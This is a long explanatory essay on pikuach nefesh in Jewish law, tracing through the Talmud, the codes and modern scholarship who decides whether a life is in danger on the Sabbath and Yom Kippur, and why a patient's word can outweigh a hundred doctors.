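# Who decides that a life is in danger on the Sabbath in Jewish law

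## What must be established before the Sabbath is set aside?

Jewish law (halakha) forbids work on the Sabbath, from Friday evening to Saturday night, but requires Jews to break that prohibition when a life may be in danger. This principle is called *pikuach nefesh*, Hebrew for "saving a life". Rabbinic authorities accept the principle but disagree about which cases it covers, and people at a bedside disagree about this too, so the law needs rules about whose judgment counts.

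Suppose a father in his late fifties has a tight pain in his chest during Friday night dinner and says he needs a hospital. A guest who is a doctor asks him a few questions, feels his pulse, and says that he has heartburn and does not need to go. The hospital is a twenty-minute drive away, and the family keeps the Sabbath, so nobody has used a phone or a car since sunset.

An observant family abstains from driving on the Sabbath because driving burns fuel, and the Torah prohibits kindling fire on that day. The biblical penalty for deliberate violation is death. Rabbinic courts stopped imposing it in antiquity, but it still shows how serious the offence is. Staying at home when a life is in danger can also be a grave wrong. A saying in the Jerusalem Talmud praises the person who hurries to save a life and calls the person who stops to ask permission a shedder of blood. In his treatise on illness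 and death, available on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the thirteenth-century Spanish authority Nahmanides applied the same saying to patients. He wrote that a dangerously ill man who refuses treatment in order to keep the Sabbath shows no piety and is guilty of bloodshed.

Peninei Halakha, a contemporary series of law books by the Israeli rabbi Eliezer Melamed, rules that if a patient maintains that he is in danger, the family should take him to be examined on the Sabbath even though the doctor disagrees. The reason given is that "the heart knows" its own bitterness (Proverbs 14:10). The ruling draws on about eighteen centuries of argument.

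### The layers of the law

A Sabbath ruling is usually based on several older texts. Later authorities seldom overturn a conclusion of the Talmud, but they argue about what it meant and how widely it applies.

| Layer | Date | What it holds on danger to life |
|---|---|---|
| Mishnah | about 200 CE | Brief rulings on feeding the sick on Yom Kippur and on rescue on the Sabbath |
| Jerusalem Talmud | about 400 | Debate on the Mishnah from the Land of Israel, including the saying against stopping to ask |
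| Babylonian Talmud | about 500–600 | The fuller and more authoritative debate, mainly in the tractate Yoma |
| Medieval commentators and codifiers | 11th–15th centuries | Rashi and the Tosafists on the Talmud; Maimonides's code; Nahmanides's treatise |
| Shulchan Aruch, by Joseph Karo | 1565, with Moses Isserles's glosses from about 1570 | Chapter 328 on illness on the Sabbath and chapter 618 on illness on Yom Kippur, both in its first part, Orach Chaim |
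| Mishnah Berurah, by Israel Meir Kagan | 1884–1907 | A commentary on Orach Chaim, with longer notes under the title Biur Halacha |
| Modern responsa | 20th century onward | Written answers to particular questions by a posek, a rabbi who issues practical rulings |

### "Live by them"

The Talmud's search for a source begins with three rabbis of the early second century, Yishmael, Akiva and Elazar ben Azarya, who were walking along a road when someone asked them how we know that saving a life overrides the Sabbath. An earlier passage had taken it for granted that danger to life overrides every commandment except the bans on idolatry, forbidden sexual relations and murder. The Steinsaltz Center suggests that the Sabbath needed its own proof because people other than the endangered person also break the law, such as whoever drives the car in the family's case.

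The passage collects seven answers and appears with a translation in *Yoma 85*, a daily page from the Talmud-study organisation Hadran. Elazar argued that if circumcision, which concerns only one of the body's 248 limbs, goes ahead on the Sabbath, then saving the whole body has an even stronger claim. Yishmael argued from the householder who may kill a burglar without knowing whether the man came to steal or to kill. Akiva pointed to the priest who must leave the altar in the middle of a sacrifice if he can testify for someone facing execution, even though his evidence may turn out to be worthless. Shimon ben Menasya, another early rabbi, reasoned that it is better to break one Sabbath for a man so that he can keep many. Shmuel, a Babylonian teacher of the third century, claimed a better proof than any of these. Leviticus 18:5 says that a person shall do the commandments and "live by them",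 and Shmuel added that he should not die by them.

Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian, held that all these proofs could be refuted except Shmuel's. A later rabbi compared Shmuel's single verse to a hot pepper worth more than a basketful of squash. To succeed, a proof had to cover danger that is real but uncertain, which the rabbis called *safek*. The examples given by Yishmael and Akiva seemed to involve uncertainty, but the Talmud answers that they did not. The burglar knows that a householder will resist being robbed and arrives ready to kill, so the danger is almost certain. In the priest's case, Abaye, Rava's contemporary, held that the court first sends two scholars to find out whether his evidence has any substance. The remaining proofs establish only that certain danger overrides the Sabbath.

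The Talmud asserts, without arguing the point, that "live by them" covers doubtful danger, though the verse doesn't mention doubt. Shulchan Aruch Harav's *Chapter 328*, from a code that Shneur Zalman of Liadi wrote around 1800, supplies the missing argument. It should be certain that a person will live by keeping a commandment, so an observance that leads into possible danger already fails the verse's condition. This is a thin inference from the wording. But the law depends on the derivation less than it seems to, because the Mishnah, completed when Shmuel was young, already contained the rule about doubtful danger, and Shmuel was finding a basis for it in the verse.

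The reason for allowing rescue still affects who may be saved. If the reason were the Sabbaths a person will keep later, nobody could break the Sabbath for a victim with an hour to live. Sheilot's *Desecrating Shabbat for Various Mental Disorders* reports that Kagan instead concluded from Shmuel's verse that the commandments give way to life itself, and that rescuers therefore also save a shoteh, a person whom the law regards as lacking sound mind and who has no duty to keep the Sabbath.

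### How much doubt the law tolerates

In the Mishnah's examples, given in Hadran's *Yoma 83*, a doubtful danger to life is enough to override the Sabbath. Rabbi Matya ben Harash permitted putting medicine into the mouth of a man with a sore throat on the Sabbath, since the pain might be a sign of something fatal. In the next ruling, people dig through a collapsed building even though they don't know whether anyone is under it, whether he is alive, or whether he is a Jew (the rule in its Talmudic form concerned Jewish lives). The Talmud's discussion treats each added doubt as a further extension of the rule. If the diggers find the upper victims dead, they may not assume the same of those below; the rabbis recalled a collapse in which the lower victims had survived.

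Jewish law often settles an uncertain fact by following the majority, but Shmuel said that it does not do so where life is at stake. If a baby is found abandoned in a town where most people are gentiles, the law presumes that he is a gentile, and a Jew who takes him in may feed him non-kosher food. But if a wall falls on him on the Sabbath, on Shmuel's view people must dig him out despite this presumption. The Tosafists, medieval commentators on the Talmud, based this exception on the words "live by them", which they took to mean that one may not let a Jew's death come about in any way.

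No one may wait to see whether the danger passes. Hadran's *Yoma 84* describes a patient who doctors estimate needs eight days of treatment, starting on a Sabbath. Waiting until nightfall would mean breaking one Sabbath instead of two, but the rabbis ruled that treatment must start at once. If the effort proves needless because the patient recovers by himself or someone else has already helped him, the rescuer has still done a good deed. Din Online's *Pikuach Nefesh on Shabbos*, a survey of the practical rules, takes this from the Shulchan Aruch. So a family that drove a patient to the hospital would not have sinned if his cardiogram turned out to be normal.

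### Why the main text is about a fast

The Talmud's fullest discussion of who judges danger is about eating on Yom Kippur, not labour on the Sabbath. Yom Kippur is the Day of Atonement, when Jews neither eat nor drink for about twenty-five hours. The Mishnah in Yoma, the tractate on the day, rules that a sick person eats on the word of experts or, if there are none, on his own word. Every community faces this question once a year because of the fast. The patient's sensations are central to it, since a doctor can only infer the hunger and weakness he feels.

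The rabbis moved from Yom Kippur to the Sabbath without comment. In the Mishnah, the cases of the sore throat and the fallen building directly follow the rulings about feeding the sick on Yom Kippur. Schwartz (2009), in *Mishnah Yoma 8:5*, notes that the two days' bans on work are very similar and fall into the same thirty-nine categories. Nahmanides quotes a case from the Jerusalem Talmud that makes the link explicit. A patient says he is able to fast, and the doctor says he does not know. Rabbi Abbahu, in the name of Rabbi Yohanan, called this a doubtful danger to life and permitted food because such danger overrides the Sabbath, applying a rule about work to a question about eating.

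Karo covered the sick on Yom Kippur in chapter 618 and the sick on the Sabbath in chapter 328, but later writers read the two chapters together. Under chapter 328, as translated in Sefaria's *Pikuach Nefesh in Shulchan Aruch*, the household must ask an expert and the patient about an injury that is not internal. These are the same two people who are consulted about food in the Mishnah. Peninei Halakha cites both chapters for the rule that a doctor who sees possible danger overrules a patient who denies it.

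The transfer has a weak point. A man who says that he must eat is reporting a need he can feel, but one who says that he must get to a hospital is making something closer to a diagnosis, and he cannot tell from chest pain which organ it comes from. Several of the limits that later authorities placed on the patient's word address this problem.

### How likely is it, and how likely must it be?

When the doctor at the table says "he does not need to go", she is judging both how likely it is that the pain comes from his heart and how likely a death must be before the Sabbath is set aside. Her training bears on the first question, which is one of fact, but a cardiologist has no special standing on the second, which is one of law.

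Suppose she privately puts the chance of a heart attack at two in a hundred. On a weekday she might well tell a friend to take an antacid and see how he feels in the morning. If that is what she means by "no danger", the family hears a medical finding, but her answer also includes her own judgment of how much risk is acceptable. Jewish law may set a lower threshold. It would be better to ask her whether she can rule out danger, and then to decide under Jewish law whether any remaining risk is enough to set the Sabbath aside.

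According to Peninei Halakha, an illness counts as dangerous if doctors normally consider it so, or if ordinary people would rush to save someone suffering from it, even if only a small minority of patients die. The law sets no numerical threshold for the risk. Childbirth is the standard example. A woman in labour goes to hospital by car on the Sabbath, although in a clear majority of cases she could give birth safely at home. The rule excludes risks that people do not generally regard as dangerous.

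Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading Jerusalem posek of the twentieth century, applied the same idea to illnesses that are only rarely fatal by asking whether most people would act immediately. Din Online reports his example of smallpox vaccination. In principle, a child should be vaccinated as soon as a doctor advises it, but most parents did not hurry, so they could not break the Sabbath for it. During a local outbreak, most people would hurry, so the law permits breaking the Sabbath to vaccinate a child, even though any one child's chance of infection is still slim.

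The example is imperfect because an outbreak raises the actual risk along with the alarm. Public alarm is also an unreliable guide, since people can panic over trivial hazards and be calm about serious ones. The test's advantage is that a family can apply it at the dinner table. Most people would call an ambulance for a man in his late fifties with a tight chest, and on Auerbach's test that is enough to set the Sabbath aside unless someone can exclude the danger.

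The danger need not arise on the Sabbath itself. Moshe Feinstein, the most influential American posek of the same period, permitted treatment where waiting until nightfall could leave a condition untreatable, or where a harmless illness might lead to a fatal one. By that reasoning, a gum abscess may be treated on the Sabbath before it spreads.

Even when a life is in danger, the treatment must be a recognised one or come from a professional, according to Shulchan Aruch Harav, though nobody has to be sure that it will work. If those present know that treatment can safely wait, the Sabbath prohibitions still apply. They must also avoid violating the Sabbath if another method is equally quick and effective. For example, if a patient cannot sleep because of the light, they should cover the lamp with a blanket, if that is safe, rather than switch it off.

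This last condition reflects an old dispute over whether danger merely overrides the Sabbath or lifts it altogether, though neither side lets the dispute delay a rescue. A note in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath 2*, the relevant chapter of Maimonides's code, gives a test case from Solomon ibn Adret, a pupil of Nahmanides. A sick man needs meat, and the only meat in the house is non-kosher. If the Sabbath is merely overridden, he should eat that meat, but if it is lifted, someone should slaughter a kosher animal for him. Karo ruled for slaughtering, which suggests that the Sabbath is lifted, yet Sheilot counts the Mishnah Berurah among the majority who say it is overridden.

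### Five possible judges

According to the sources, the estimate of danger may come from the patient, the doctor, a bystander, a rabbi or the law's own list of dangerous conditions.

If a condition is on the list, nobody's opinion is needed to set the Sabbath aside. The Shulchan Aruch states, "An internal wound does not need approval" (trans. Berger, 2018), and the household acts even if the patient says nothing. Peninei Halakha explains that the sages drew up such categories from experience, so each entry is an old factual estimate that has become law.

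Bystanders are the next to judge the danger. If they think a life might be at risk, they do whatever is needed, and they consult a doctor, nurse or medic only when they cannot tell. The patient's and doctor's opinions matter most when they conflict, as they do at this dinner.

The threshold for setting aside the Sabbath is a matter for rabbis, yet the Jerusalem Talmud says it is to a rabbi's disgrace if people consult him in an emergency, because he should have taught them the answer beforehand. The Babylonian Talmud likewise exempts rescuers from asking a court. Whoever sees a child fall into the sea spreads a net and pulls him out, even though the net will also catch fish, which is itself a Sabbath labour. Din Online adds that people should ask when time is not pressing. A man with chest pain cannot wait, so his family must act on what their rabbi has already taught them.

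## Why is a patient believed against a hundred doctors?

When a patient says he needs a hospital and the doctor disagrees, the patient's judgment prevails under Jewish law. The ruling comes from a passage about eating on Yom Kippur, which concludes that a sick man may eat if he says he needs to, even if a hundred doctors disagree. But the oldest text in that passage seems to put the doctors' judgment first, and the rabbis took more than two centuries to reach the later rule.

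### The Mishnah puts experts first

Under Mishnah Yoma 8:5, if a pregnant woman smells food on Yom Kippur, the people around her feed her until she feels restored. A sick person is fed on the advice of experts or, if no experts are present, at his own request until he says "enough". On a plain reading, the patient's word counts only when no doctor is available.

In *The Heart Knows its Own Bitterness* (2016), the legal historian Ayelet Hoffmann Libson describes early rabbinic law as a system that gave authority to experts. She thinks the rabbis had their own reasons to respect expertise. As she notes in her book *Law and Self-Knowledge in the Talmud*, they had no power to coerce anyone, so their standing depended on what they knew.

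The parallel passage in the Tosefta (Yoma 4:2), a collection of rulings from about the same period as the Mishnah, looks stricter still. It says that Rabbi Akiva used to dismiss his students from the study hall so that parents would go and feed their children. It also says that Shammai, an earlier sage, did not want to feed his son, and the other sages ordered him to do it with his own hand. Libson concludes that the rabbis used exemptions from the fast sparingly, and that this passage does not clearly show that human life overrides everything. The stories support only part of this, since in both of them the rabbis want the children to eat, and no child is said to be ill. Still, the sages would hardly have needed to order Shammai to feed his son if everyone had taken exemptions for granted.

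In *Patient Autonomy in Talmudic Context* (2016), the doctor Zackary Berger and the rabbi Joshua Cahan instead read the Mishnah as being about how much a patient should eat. On their reading, everyone agrees that he should eat if fasting will harm him, but no more than necessary. Experts can name a minimum, whereas the patient will probably overestimate, so people go by his appetite only if they have no better guide. They compare him to the pregnant woman, who gets a little sauce first and then small amounts of food, although the sauce is not in the Mishnah itself.

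If this reading is right, the Mishnah never addressed a patient and a doctor who disagree about whether he should eat at all, and later rabbis had nothing to overturn. The editors of the Babylonian Talmud, however, assumed that the Mishnah was about whether to eat, so they had to deal with a contradiction.

### Yannai's ruling

Rabbi Yannai, who taught in the Land of Israel in the third century, soon after the Mishnah was complete, ruled that if a sick person says he needs to eat and a doctor says he does not, one listens to the sick person. The reason given is half a verse from Proverbs, "The heart knows the bitterness of its soul". The full verse is about private sorrow and joy, and does not mention illness.

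The Talmud's anonymous editors object that the ruling is too obvious for Yannai to have needed to state it. They answer that without it, people might have supposed that the doctor is surer of the facts. Sefaria's *Fasting, Health and Decision Making in the Talmud* has the whole exchange, but its translation makes the argument look fuller than it is. Posen Library's *The Talmud on Observing the Fast* prints the same translation with brackets around the words that the translator, Adin Steinsaltz, added to explain the text. One of his additions is the statement that a sick person "knows the intensity of his pain and weakness". The original has the verse, the word "obvious", and the suggestion that a doctor might be more certain.

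It is not clear, then, why the editors thought the ruling obvious. Steinsaltz's explanation is that a person knows himself better than anyone else does. But when the editors raise the same objection a few lines later, about doctors who disagree with one another, they give their own reason, which is that the law resolves doubts about danger to life leniently. Either reason would fit Yannai's case, and later readers have disagreed about which one supports the rule.

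The Jerusalem Talmud gives the same ruling without citing the verse. If the doctor says that the patient can fast and the patient says that he cannot, the patient's view is followed. If the doctor says that he cannot fast and the patient says that he can, the doctor's view is followed. Berger and Cahan explain both results by one principle, that a disagreement about danger is itself a doubtful danger, so the patient eats if either of them says he should. The Babylonian editors gave each result its own reason. A patient who says he needs food knows something the doctor doesn't, while one who denies needing it may be confused by his illness.

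### From one doctor to a hundred

The editors then set Yannai's ruling against the Mishnah. Under the Mishnah, people feed a patient at the word of experts, which implies that they do not feed him at his own word. A rabbi of Yannai's time could not simply contradict the Mishnah, so the editors had to show that the Mishnah meant something else.

They first proposed that the Mishnah is about a patient who says he does not need food. It would then make sense to consult experts, and the plural "experts" would fit if the doctors were divided. But the next sentence of the Mishnah lets the patient eat on his own word when no experts are there, so he must have said that he needs food.

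So the editors declared that the Mishnah had words missing, as they did elsewhere when a text would not fit. With the gap filled, it reads roughly as follows: people consult experts when the patient says he does not need to eat, but if he says he does and only one expert disagrees, they feed him on his own word. The sentence about having no experts now means having fewer than two. The patient outweighs one doctor but not two, which in effect makes him one voter among several, as Berger and Cahan observe.

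Mar bar Rav Ashi, a fifth-century Babylonian rabbi, refused to count opinions. He ruled that whenever a patient says "I need", people listen to him even if a hundred doctors disagree, and he quoted Proverbs 14:10 again. The editors objected to this ruling too, because the Mishnah described a town without a doctor. They again answered by filling a gap in the Mishnah's wording, so that if the patient says he needs to eat, "there are no experts there at all". On this reading, the law treats doctors as absent once the patient says he needs to eat, even if they are in the room.

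This is close to the reverse of what the Mishnah appears to say, and would be hard to defend as a reading of its words. But the ruling departed less from earlier ones than the method suggests. Yannai had already accepted the patient's word over one doctor's, and the Jerusalem Talmud had done the same without citing a verse. Mar bar Rav Ashi extended the rule to any number of doctors.

### The rule in the codes

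In Orach Chaim 618:1, Karo adopted Mar bar Rav Ashi's ruling that if a patient says "I need to eat", people heed him even if a hundred doctors say that he doesn't. *Pikuaḥ Nefesh on Yom Kippur*, a study sheet from the Freehof Institute, an institute of progressive Jewish law, translates Karo's text with Kagan's notes. Shneur Zalman's version, in the chapter *Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, adds that the patient does not have to say that his life is in danger. "Give me food" is enough, as is "I cannot bear the fast because of my sickness".

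The patient is believed only if he knows that it is Yom Kippur. If it is not obvious that he knows, somebody must tell him, because, as Kagan explains, he may have forgotten. If he still asks for food after hearing the date, the household feeds him at once, without further questions. Avraham Steinberg's encyclopedia of Jewish medical ethics adds that nobody should frighten him with the news.

The codes also let the patient decide how much to eat. When people feed a patient on the advice of experts, they normally give him less than the volume of a large date at a time, with pauses of several minutes between portions, because eating that volume within a short time is the full offence. Doctors can waive the limit if small portions are not enough. A patient who knows for himself that he must eat is given food and told, in Shneur Zalman's wording, that today is Yom Kippur, that he should eat a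 full amount if he knows or suspects that anything less would endanger him, and that he should otherwise eat in small portions. If Berger and Cahan are right that the Mishnah suspected the patient of overestimating, the law has reversed on quantity too, since it now relies on his judgment of how much he needs.

A more troubling case is a patient who asks for food that the doctors say will harm him. Shneur Zalman and Kagan both rule that people should listen to the patient. Shneur Zalman reasons that the patient "certainly" needs the food, because he knows what day it is and asks anyway.

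Someone could reasonably disagree with this ruling, because a mistaken patient may lose his life here and not just a fast, as in the ordinary case. "Live by them" is as good an argument for the doctors as for him. The ruling was probably less dangerous around 1800, when doctors often kept feverish patients on very little food and a hungry man might do well to ignore them. Today a patient waiting for emergency surgery may feel hungry and ask for dinner, but he cannot feel the risk that the contents of his stomach will get into his lungs under anaesthetic.

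### Does he know, would he lie, or is doubt enough?

The sources give more than one reason for believing the patient, often in the same sentence. According to the verse, he knows something about himself that no one else can know. Kagan adds that "we do not presume that people wish to transgress", so a man who asks to break the fast must feel that he has to. In the Jerusalem Talmud's view, any credible claim of danger creates a doubt, and doubt is enough, so neither reason is needed. The medieval commentator Rabbenu Hananel also includes the rule about doubt in his comment on the Babylonian passage.

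All of these support feeding the man who contradicts a hundred doctors. They lead to different rulings in other cases, most of which are in Shneur Zalman's chapter.

| Case | Ruling | "He knows his own need" | "He would not ask without need" | "Any credible claim of danger wins" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He asks for food and a hundred doctors see no need | He eats | Explains it | Shows that he is sincere, not that he is right | Explains it if his word alone raises a real doubt |
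| He asks for food and the doctors say it will harm him | He eats | Explains why the need is real, not why it outweighs the harm | Shows only that he is sincere | Does not explain it, since there is danger either way |
| He asks for food but may not know the date | Someone tells him the date first | Explains it in part | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| He says he does not know and a doctor sees no need | He fasts | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it only if his uncertainty counts for nothing |
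| He says nothing, one doctor sees a need and two do not | He fasts | Explains it, since he has claimed nothing | Explains it, since he has asked for nothing | Does not explain it |
| He denies a need and a doctor sees one | He eats | Needs the further claim that illness has confused him | Explains why his denial proves little | Explains it |

The explanation from doubt is hardest to defend when the patient is silent and the doctors disagree. If any credible claim of danger were enough, one qualified doctor who says "he must eat" should prevail over two who disagree. But Shneur Zalman rules that one doctor does not outweigh two unless he is far more learned, even though an untrained patient outweighs a hundred. A defender could reply that two doctors against one leave no real doubt, while a patient's own claim always leaves some. That may be right, but then the patient's claim is special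 in a way that the rule about doubt does not explain.

A patient's self-knowledge can outweigh a doctor's opinion, within limits. When a patient says he doesn't know whether he needs food and a doctor says he doesn't need it, Shneur Zalman has him fast, because most patients have no expertise in their own illness. If the patient is a doctor who understands his condition, his saying "I don't know" is enough for him to be fed. So the ordinary patient knows how weak he feels and whether he can go on, but he doesn't know his disease better than the doctor does, and his self-knowledge is useful only when he has reached a view about it.

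Jewish law also presumes that a patient who asks for food on Yom Kippur does so in good faith. The Torah punishes eating that day with *karet*, being cut off by God, so a believer has a strong reason not to ask unless he needs the food. A patient who refuses food risks no such punishment and may be refusing out of piety, so his refusal is much weaker evidence of his physical condition. This is also why the patient is reminded that it is Yom Kippur. A request from a man who has lost track of the date doesn't show how badly he needs food, but if he still asks after the reminder, he means that he thinks he cannot keep the fast.

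The patient's good faith does not make him right, though. The hundred doctors think he is mistaken, not lying, and even a devout man can be mistaken when he is frightened. The explanation is also weaker for someone who does not normally fast, since he gives up nothing by asking to eat.

Kagan and Shneur Zalman combine the two ideas, apparently because they saw that neither is sufficient alone. They argue that we do not take the patient for a sinner, so he must really feel the need, and that a person who feels a need is the best witness to it. The first step is about the patient's honesty and the second is about his accuracy. This combined argument fits the table better than any single explanation, but it is weak in the case of harmful food, because an honest and accurate report of hunger does not answer the doctors' warning.

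The father at dinner fits the first step very well, because he has kept the Sabbath for years and would not ask for a car lightly. He fits the second less well, since his claim is closer to a diagnosis than to a report of what he feels, so the case for believing him depends more on the doubt.

### Self-knowledge and autonomy

Modern scholars have been more interested in the verse than in the doubt. Libson treats the passage as one example of a wider change. She argues that the rabbis of the Mishnah looked for evidence an outsider could verify, while those of the Babylonian Talmud gave increasing weight to what people know about their own bodies and states of mind. She thinks the change reflects a worry about how far the law's authority should reach and an attempt to leave room for individual experience.

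In her article on the rule, Libson writes that by the late rabbinic period, the rabbis held that only the patient can make critical decisions about prolonging life, based on physical and psychological needs and desires. She relates this to ideas of the self among the rabbis' Christian contemporaries. She also separates the named rabbis' rulings from the work of the later editors, who in her view gave the verse a religious meaning as well as a medical one. On this reading, only the person fasting can assess the bitterness for which he may be atoning, so only he can choose whether to risk pain, and even his life, to atone for it.

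This would explain why the editors cited a verse about bitterness when they could have used the rule about doubt. It might also help explain the case of the medieval rabbi Isaac ben Asher, whom some admired and others criticised for fasting until he died. But it fits badly with the next line of the Talmud, in which a doctor who says "eat" overrules a patient who wants to fast. If individuals could choose to risk their lives for atonement, that patient should have been allowed to fast. Libson's account of the change in reasoning is more convincing than her claim about who decides. The Jerusalem Talmud shows that patients could already overrule doctors on the basis of doubt, so the new element in Babylonia was an argument based on what the patient knows.

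Berger and Cahan approach the passage through medical ethics, where "autonomy" has had several meanings. It first meant informed consent, the patient's right to understand the risks of what doctors propose. It later included a choice between treatments that are about equally good. In its fullest sense, it means that doctors should seek out the patient's own values and let them shape the decision. The philosopher David Shatz had argued that Jewish law allows choice where the right treatment is unclear, but not this last kind of autonomy, because the law has already fixed the values.

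Berger and Cahan disagree with Shatz. They point out that the Talmud's editors could have relied on the rule that even a slight chance of death sets the fast aside, since a patient who says "I must eat" surely raises a slight chance. The editors could have stopped there, as the Jerusalem Talmud did, but they chose to say that the patient has knowledge of a kind no expert can have, which is why the number of experts is irrelevant. Berger and Cahan infer that doctors should actively ask for this knowledge and give it equal weight with expert opinion. They also raise the possibility that a patient who is clearly not confused could refuse food.

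Their point about the reasoning is good, and it does not depend on the outcome, which doubt alone would have produced. However, "equal weight" describes neither half of the passage. A patient who claims a need overrides the doctors, but a single doctor can override a patient who denies one. Equal weight would not produce this asymmetry, but a law that leans towards keeping people alive would.

### Beyond the sickbed

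Some non-Orthodox Jews have applied the rule to questions unrelated to fasting. In 1992 Harold Schulweis, a Conservative rabbi, used it in a debate about homosexuality. Gay men and women had told him that they had not chosen their attraction and that discovering it had been painful. He compared them to the patient on Yom Kippur whose word outweighs that of a hundred doctors, and argued that nobody could call an involuntary orientation immoral.

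Soloman and Pearce (2022), in *Nothing About Us Without Us*, make the rule one of two principles for a new kind of Jewish law-making, along with the saying that a judge has only what his eyes see. They draw on the American legal scholar Robert Cover, who wrote about the power of communities to create their own law, and they want the people who live under the law to shape it instead of its official interpreters. Their title is a slogan of the disability rights movement. On their reading, the Talmud moved expertise first from rabbis to doctors and then from both to the individual, who becomes the judge of his own case.

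The Trans Halakha Project, which they use as an example, has since produced rulings, and it published eleven of them in March 2023. At the time, Laynie Soloman was teaching at SVARA, the queer and radical yeshiva where the project is based. Reconstructing Judaism's *Euphoric Halakhah* gives one of the questions behind the project, which is what blessing a person should say over a daily dose of testosterone gel. SVARA lists "the heart knows" among the principles behind the rulings, and it takes this to mean that self-knowledge is real expertise.

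These writers use the rule differently. Schulweis used it as the Talmud does, to establish a fact. Gay people are the best witnesses to whether they chose their orientation, and he needed a separate moral argument to get from that fact to his conclusion. Soloman and Pearce give the individual a say in what the law should be. The patient on Yom Kippur has no such say, because the rabbis have already decided that danger overrides the fast, and he supplies the missing fact about himself.

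The codes weaken this natural objection to Soloman and Pearce. Shneur Zalman prescribes a speech in which the household tells the patient the legal standard and leaves him to apply it. Nobody checks whether what he calls a danger counts as one in law. He cannot change the rule, but for the length of a meal he judges how it applies to him, and Soloman and Pearce are right that this is unusual. This authority still falls well short of making rules for other people, or of deciding which blessing everyone in his position should say.

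### Need or choice?

A similar objection applies to reading a right of free choice into the passage. The patient overrides the doctors by saying "I need", not by saying that he would prefer to eat or has thought about the fast and decided against it. Shneur Zalman does accept "give me food", which sounds like a bare wish, but he treats it as evidence of need, because a person who knows it is a fast day and still wants food presumably needs it.

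The rule also protects only a patient's request to eat, not his refusal. Shneur Zalman applies Genesis 9:5, in which God demands a reckoning for a person's own blood, to a patient who knows that he must eat but is strict with himself. He adds that if the law permits someone to eat and he does not want to, people feed him against his will. The rule therefore protects the request because it leads to food, and not because the patient is free to choose, since that freedom would also protect his refusal.

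Berger and Cahan could answer that their claim is about knowledge, and that the person who knows most about his own condition should therefore have the largest part in deciding what to do about it. That is persuasive for some modern decisions, such as weighing a longer life against more pain, because only the patient can say how bad the pain is. But the Talmud's case involves no such weighing. The patient's knowledge matters there because it helps to settle the facts, and once they are settled the law has one answer.

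According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Sanhedrin 73a is one of the most compelling sources for rabbinic authorities who want to give patients some freedom to refuse treatment. There the Talmud derives a duty to restore a person's life and health from the duty to return his lost property. These authorities reason that since an owner may give up his property, a seriously ill patient may sometimes forgo the restoration of his health. Unlike the verse in Proverbs, this argument doesn't depend on what the patient knows.

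The difference would show if a patient felt perfectly able to fast but found it unpleasant and told his family that he needed to eat. They would feed him, since the law requires them to stop asking questions once he knows what day it is. He would have broken the fast, though his family would have done nothing wrong.

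## When does a doctor overrule a patient who denies danger?

Suppose instead that the father says the tightness in his chest is only heartburn, and the guest who is a doctor wants him in a hospital. Here Jewish law sides with the doctor. Under the second half of Rabbi Yannai's ruling, if a doctor says that a sick person needs to eat on Yom Kippur and the patient says he does not, people listen to the doctor. The Talmud explains, in colloquial Aramaic, that *tunba* has taken hold of the patient. Hadran translates the word as "confusion", while Klapper (2021), in *CMTL Yom Kippur Reader*, prefers "stupor". Maimonides included both halves of the ruling in his code, according to OU Torah's *Feeding a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*.

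So a patient who claims a need overrides any number of doctors, but a single doctor can overrule him if he denies one. The doctor doesn't have to predict death. Asher ben Yehiel, a leading authority of around 1300, pointed out that doctors don't talk that way. As Klapper reports his view, they say that without food the illness may get worse and put the patient in danger. Shneur Zalman's *Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur* sets the same low standard. By that standard, the guest only has to say that the father's condition could become dangerous if he waits, without diagnosing a heart attack.

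### A doctor who does not know

The Jerusalem Talmud treats both halves of the rule as settled and goes on to Rabbi Abbahu's harder case, in which the patient says he can fast on Yom Kippur and the doctor does not know. The patient eats, because his life may be in danger. A note to the translation on Sefaria explains that a rule about the Sabbath applies to the fast because breaking the Sabbath is a capital crime and eating on Yom Kippur is not, so possible danger that justifies breaking the Sabbath certainly justifies eating on Yom Kippur.

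Shneur Zalman defends the ruling by arguing that people would have fed the patient if the doctor had said the illness might get worse. An undecided doctor has not excluded that possibility, so they feed the patient in this case too, even if this means adding one doubt to another. But a doctor who says he is unfamiliar with the illness counts as an ordinary person, and his opinion has no effect either way. So the father goes to hospital if a doctor has examined him and can't tell whether he is in danger, but a dermatologist who says he knows nothing about hearts doesn't affect the family's decision.

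In the reverse case, where the doctor sees no need for food and the patient is unsure, Orach Chaim 618:5 rules that the patient fasts. A doctor's "I don't know" differs from an ordinary patient's because the household learns from it that an examination did not exclude danger, while they learn nothing new from the patient's. Without this difference, Shneur Zalman's argument would seem to apply equally to the patient, since people would have fed him if he had said he needed food, and he hasn't ruled out needing it.

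Immanuel Jakobovits, later Chief Rabbi in Britain, sorted the possible combinations into a detailed chart for his *Jewish Medical Ethics* (1959). For an ordinary patient and one doctor who knows the illness, Shneur Zalman's rules produce these results:

| | Doctor says he needs food | Doctor does not know | Doctor says he does not need food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient says he needs food | Eats | Eats | Eats |
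| Patient does not know | Eats | Eats | Fasts |
| Patient says he does not need food | Eats | Eats | Fasts |

Shneur Zalman does not discuss the case where the patient and the doctor are both unsure, but the result follows from Abbahu's case, since an unsure patient has less reason to fast than a confident one. The last two rows are identical, so when there is only one doctor, a patient who says "I don't need it" is treated the same as one who says "I don't know". Although a patient can establish a reason to eat by himself, his denial does not remove the doctor's reason.

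### Does anyone have to show that the patient is confused?

The Talmud describes every patient who contradicts his doctor in this way as confused. Shneur Zalman writes more cautiously that the patient "may have spoken out of confusion", because he is too weak to feel how ill he is. This is a presumption that nobody tests at the bedside. It no longer applies if a doctor agrees with the patient, but Shneur Zalman doesn't say that the patient can rebut it alone by being calm and articulate.

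In Jewish law, a patient who claims a need is much harder to overrule than one who denies it. A doctor's disagreement is enough to discount a denial, but discounting a claimed need requires knowing something about the particular patient. Melamed's chapter *Who Determines Danger?* discusses a patient who is known to be excessively fearful and whose caregiver is certain that he is in no danger. He should not eat, unless he is aware that he worries too much and is still sure that he must.

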